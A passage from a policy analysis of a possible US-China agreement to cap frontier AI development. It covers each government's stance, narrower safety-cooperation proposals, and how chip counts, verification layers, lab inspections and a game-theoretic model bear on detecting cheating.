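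Bessent's reason for refusing a pause is a prediction about China, so it would be much weaker if Beijing offered to stop and let inspectors check. The Center for American Progress sees this as a possible opening but says the administration might still refuse. In May, Bessent had said he did not think there would be any talks on AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected the United States to put its own practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world", which is very different from negotiating equal ceilings.

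Trump has opposed limits more directly. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, Reuters reported. On the day he received Xi, he wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

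Xi has sounded more willing. At the White House he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He had used similar language when he opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. But he did not attach a ceiling on training or chips to that goal. In Shenzhen he also called for wider use of AI to upgrade industry.

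Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that observers widely read as Beijing's conditions. In the post, which the Center for American Progress quotes in translation, the broadcaster asked the two sides first to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It also asked the United States to prove that any rules would bind its own companies, and suggested third-party audits of companies such as Anthropic. Dodge and Hochberg have the same suspicion about China. Inspections that applied equally to both countries would partly address both concerns.

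Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and several Chinese colleagues met Western researchers in Beijing and signed a statement calling for international "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These red lines overlap with the aims of a treaty, but they restrict what an AI system may do without capping a country's computing power.

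### Narrower alternatives

Many analysts who doubt that a treaty is possible still want the two countries to work together on safety. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) proposes that technical experts from both governments meet regularly without negotiating anything. They would start with three dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for these dangers and what it does about them. Export controls, restrictions on open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

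MacCarthy and Schonander take as their model the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, because each thought the policy sensible anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the disappointing Geneva talks that year partly on the United States sending technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. They would postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing models until the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they cite, would go further and seek agreements that placed some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

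Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, and the two would share methods for detecting dangerous abilities. They would decide what to share by weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He treats binding agreements as a bonus, and would reject a Chinese offer to do more work on safety in return for looser chip controls.

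Parallel work avoids the problem of cheating because neither side promises anything, but without promises it does little to reduce the pressure to race. A company or government that would slow down only if its rival did too gets no assurance of that from exchanging testing methods. Sheehan responds that each side now assumes the worst about the other, and that seeing real safety work could make the race less reckless, though he accepts that this may not be enough.

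Other proposals would prepare for a limit without committing anyone to it. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington innovation policy think tank, published 23 recommendations in response to "Pacing the Frontier". It wants the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous. If developers began research of those kinds, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff into safety research or practical applications. IFP regards the dangers as plausible but hard to evaluate, so it favours measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless.

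Several of these measures concern verification. A consortium of government and industry would build test facilities and a data centre designed so that outsiders could check how its chips were used. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other country's help, similar to the satellites used to verify SALT I. The United States would also use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly.

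IFP would also tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and give the United States more time to deal with the risks. With a longer lead, the United States could slow down alone for longer before China caught up. But Washington would give up more by accepting equal ceilings, and China complains that the existing controls are an attempt to hold it back.

The Center for American Progress concentrates on the talks. Shortly before the September dialogue, it proposed a channel for urgent warnings, which Trump and Xi agreed on later that month. It also wanted the two governments to define what kind of threat would justify a slowdown, set up a working group on how to carry one out, and publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. The United States might gain from publishing some of its research even if China did not reciprocate, because safer Chinese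 models would also reduce the danger to Americans.

R Street supports talks too, along with crisis channels and voluntary norms, but it would not do this preparatory work with China. It warns negotiators against producing "verifiable metrics" as well as binding commitments, because it expects the metrics to lead to commitments. IFP wants such measures ready because they would help the two governments agree on a limit quickly if they ever decided they needed one.

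## Whether cheating could be detected in time

A government that signed a limit would need to learn of a breach while it could still respond. Its inspectors would have to count the other country's AI chips, look for any it had not declared, and check what the declared chips were doing. The whole system would be about as good as its weakest step, because a cheater would exploit that step, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

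### Counting chips and finding undeclared sites

Choussat and Khoja's audit of chip producers' sales records would supply the total number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking those chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because such sites may be hard to spot and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They could start at once if both governments let them in. For new chips, Baker and colleagues suggest tracing random samples from the factory until they are destroyed.

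The count is least reliable for chips that companies sold before anyone kept track. Plan A expects governments to trace 98.5 per cent of chips, which would still leave 15,000 missing in a country with a million. The count also depends on honest records from Chinese factories, which will matter more as China builds its own chip industry.

Satellite images and electricity use could point to an undeclared site. However, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, and electricity has many other uses. To find hidden sites, they also rely on employees to report secret projects and on intelligence agencies to look for them.

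### Six layers of checks

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | State in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Early versions exist, probably not secure against a government |
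| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Taps and methods of analysis need development |
| Power and other sensors | Readings show whether chips did more work than their owner declared | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to set up, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Precedented, but staff may lie |
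| Intelligence gathering | Each government uses its own spies and intercepts | Precedented, but hard for third parties to check |

Chip-level monitoring would give the clearest view, but chip security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high-level certificate. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

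Separate devices avoid some of this trouble, because engineers can design them purely for security and attach them to existing chips. The sensor layer would also need computers that both countries trusted, to rerun random parts of a declared training run and check that the results matched. Power readings would show whether the chips had done any extra work. Each government would have to make sure that the other's devices were not spying on it.

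Baker and colleagues think a country could probably get around the first three layers until research and testing have gone much further. The three that rely on people could start sooner. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart similarly found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, although engineers might design and test one type of secure add-on processor in under two years.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

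Choussat and Khoja would do without most of this technology. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's AI companies. Inspectors could walk through data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. The companies already keep most of these records, and inspectors could use AI agents to search them.

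Inspectors with this access could check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips. They could see which skills a post-training dataset was designed to teach, how long AI agents worked without supervision, and whether the largest computing jobs were for research into stronger models. Verifying a treaty that restricted automated AI research would require this kind of information.

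Whole-lab inspection would expose each country's secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies and departing employees already take these, but an inspector with access to a company's code and messages could learn far more than a typical leak reveals. Some data centres may also do military or intelligence work, which neither government would want the other to see. Whole-lab inspection covers only the laboratories that inspectors know about, so Choussat and Khoja still need the chip count to rule out a secret one. They base their confidence on precedents such as START's inspections, not on a trial at an AI company.

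### The size of a hidden run

The higher the cap, the more chips a cheater has to hide. At an effective 10^15 operations per second, one chip performs about 7.8 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. Dividing the cap by that figure gives the number of chips needed to reach it in that time.

| Training cap | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Cost at $30,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 130 | $4 million |
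| 10^25 FLOP | about 1,290 | $39 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 12,900 | $390 million |

A lower cap is therefore easier to break without detection. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for operations that use thousands of chips for several months. The layers would cover a run at 10^26 FLOP but not necessarily one at 10^24, the cap in the MIRI draft. An inaccurate chip count could hide a breach of even the higher cap, since the 15,000 missing chips in the earlier example would be enough for a run at 10^26 FLOP if one organisation could gather them.

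The same arithmetic applies to a method that Scher and Thiergart consider promising. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and slow the connections between groups, so that the chips could serve customers but not train a large model together. A single group of 128 could still perform about 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so the method suits a high cap much better than MIRI's lower one.

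A small breach does less harm if the cap is low. Developers had trained dozens of models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so a country that secretly trained one more would gain little. To get ahead of existing models, it would need a much larger training run or much better methods. A low cap therefore gives inspectors a better chance of noticing a cheater before it reaches a dangerous level than a cap near the frontier, which leaves almost no margin.

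Declared data centres would need the continuous checks in MIRI's draft even under the higher cap, because 100,000 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days.

### Why a compute cap weakens

A fixed cap allows stronger models each year as training methods improve. The MIRI draft cites a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, consistent with the three estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which range from just under threefold to about fourfold. At the threefold rate, a model that needs 12,900 chips today would need 4,300 after one year and about 130 after a little over four. Inspectors enforcing a cap of 10^26 FLOP would then have to look for projects as small as those that could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP today.

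AI progress may have sped up in 2026. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

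If better methods caused the change, a compute cap would now weaken much faster than the older estimates suggest, but if OpenAI simply used more computation, a cap could have prevented the change. The loss curve alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that both contributed, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and extra computing power at about the same time. If so, part of the acceleration is catching up and may not last.

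Broader indexes of AI capability do not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively explains the difference by suggesting that models vary in how well they use longer outputs. The loss data are a good reason to review any cap often, but negotiators cannot tell from them how fast to lower it.

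Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers base shared limits partly on loss. A limit on loss would not weaken as training became more efficient, because loss measures the model rather than the computation used to train it. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. This omission is large because, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its models improved greatly through later training. Inspectors would also have to test the other country's unreleased models, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

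### Checking limits on research

The MIRI draft would restrict research to slow the erosion of its cap, but these restrictions are harder to check than the cap itself. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of those innovations using less computing power than eight H100s provide. MIRI's draft requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

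Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds for frontier models, a treaty that restricted only algorithms would leave the larger source of progress unrestricted.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, many of them directed at people and organisations. Full-time auditors could work inside AI companies, as resident inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI tools could screen a company's code and report only suspected violations. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer their families asylum. The American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand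 short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, though none has ever used this right. MIRI's draft is weaker on this point, because a country could veto an inspection of its own territory.

Inspectors would be helped by the small number of frontier researchers. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to test its ideas, which would make it easier to find. Scher guesses informally that a legal ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. But AI systems may soon do much of the research. They are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, and no reward or offer of asylum would persuade them to report a secret project.

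### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Their instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban would require some on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that these numbers reflected how much doubt each government was prepared to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. An AI treaty could similarly cover large data centres but leave out small sites or research.

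Daley expects a similar dispute over a compute limit. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, so the other side is less certain that the country is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that uncertainty to demand more proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can make this worse, because an AI system that finds a forbidden run in a data centre's records may also reveal how the laboratory operates or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips.

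Daley proposes to slow this cycle by letting the inspected country check what information inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Trusted experts would also test possible ways of cheating, so that critics could not cite every imaginable method as proof that verification was hopeless. Scientists from several countries spent two decades on similar joint work for a nuclear test ban, which is far too long for AI.

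Whole-lab inspection would remove much of the doubt about known laboratories, but it requires access that Daley expects governments to resist granting. He also stresses speed. If inspectors discover a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model, their government learns of the violation too late to prevent it.

### How long a pause could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate when timely detection becomes too expensive. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause AI development. If the follower secretly resumed, it would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its earlier progress came from the leader's ideas and it would have fewer left to copy as the gap closed. The time the leader has to respond is this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting its own programme.

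The time available to detect cheating shrinks during a pause, even while both countries comply. They keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later makes faster progress. If computing power doubles every six months, the time such a programme needs to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out without an answer. Monitoring detects a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, so the programme escapes detection throughout a window of *w* months with probability e^(−*mw*). Keeping to the pause pays at least as well as cheating when

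2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*))

This requires *m* × *w* to be at least 0.383. Cooperation gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, and monitoring reduces that payoff by 27 × *m*. Neither country will therefore accept a monitoring rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 a month. Dividing 0.383 by that rate gives the shortest window that can support an agreement, about 6.9 months.

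In the example, the window falls to that length after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last through month 31.8. The model stops applying then because the example's 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months but would start with only 12, so the agreement would never begin.

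Gan assumed these inputs rather than estimating them from evidence, and small changes to them affect the results. If the leader took two months to restart, cooperation would last 10.9 months instead of 18.9. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original monitoring cost. Gan also assumed that overtaking the paused leader would be decisive, although in the example the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first after the pause ended.

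In Gan's model, even when monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Few governments that feared a decisive breakout would accept those odds. Cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring at the start and reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Gan's calculation also leaves out the harm from secrets that inspections might expose, which is Daley's main concern.

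Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Cheaper monitoring would help, but halving its cost would keep the agreement going for only about three years if Gan's equations are extended to a longer pause. The comparison is rough, because Plan A would pause at a more advanced level of AI than the example does.

In this model, growth in computing power shortens the window. Under Plan A, data centre construction would continue during the slowdown, which would shorten the window further. The MIRI draft's limit on chip production would slow this shortening, and a fixed ceiling on each country's chips would stop it.
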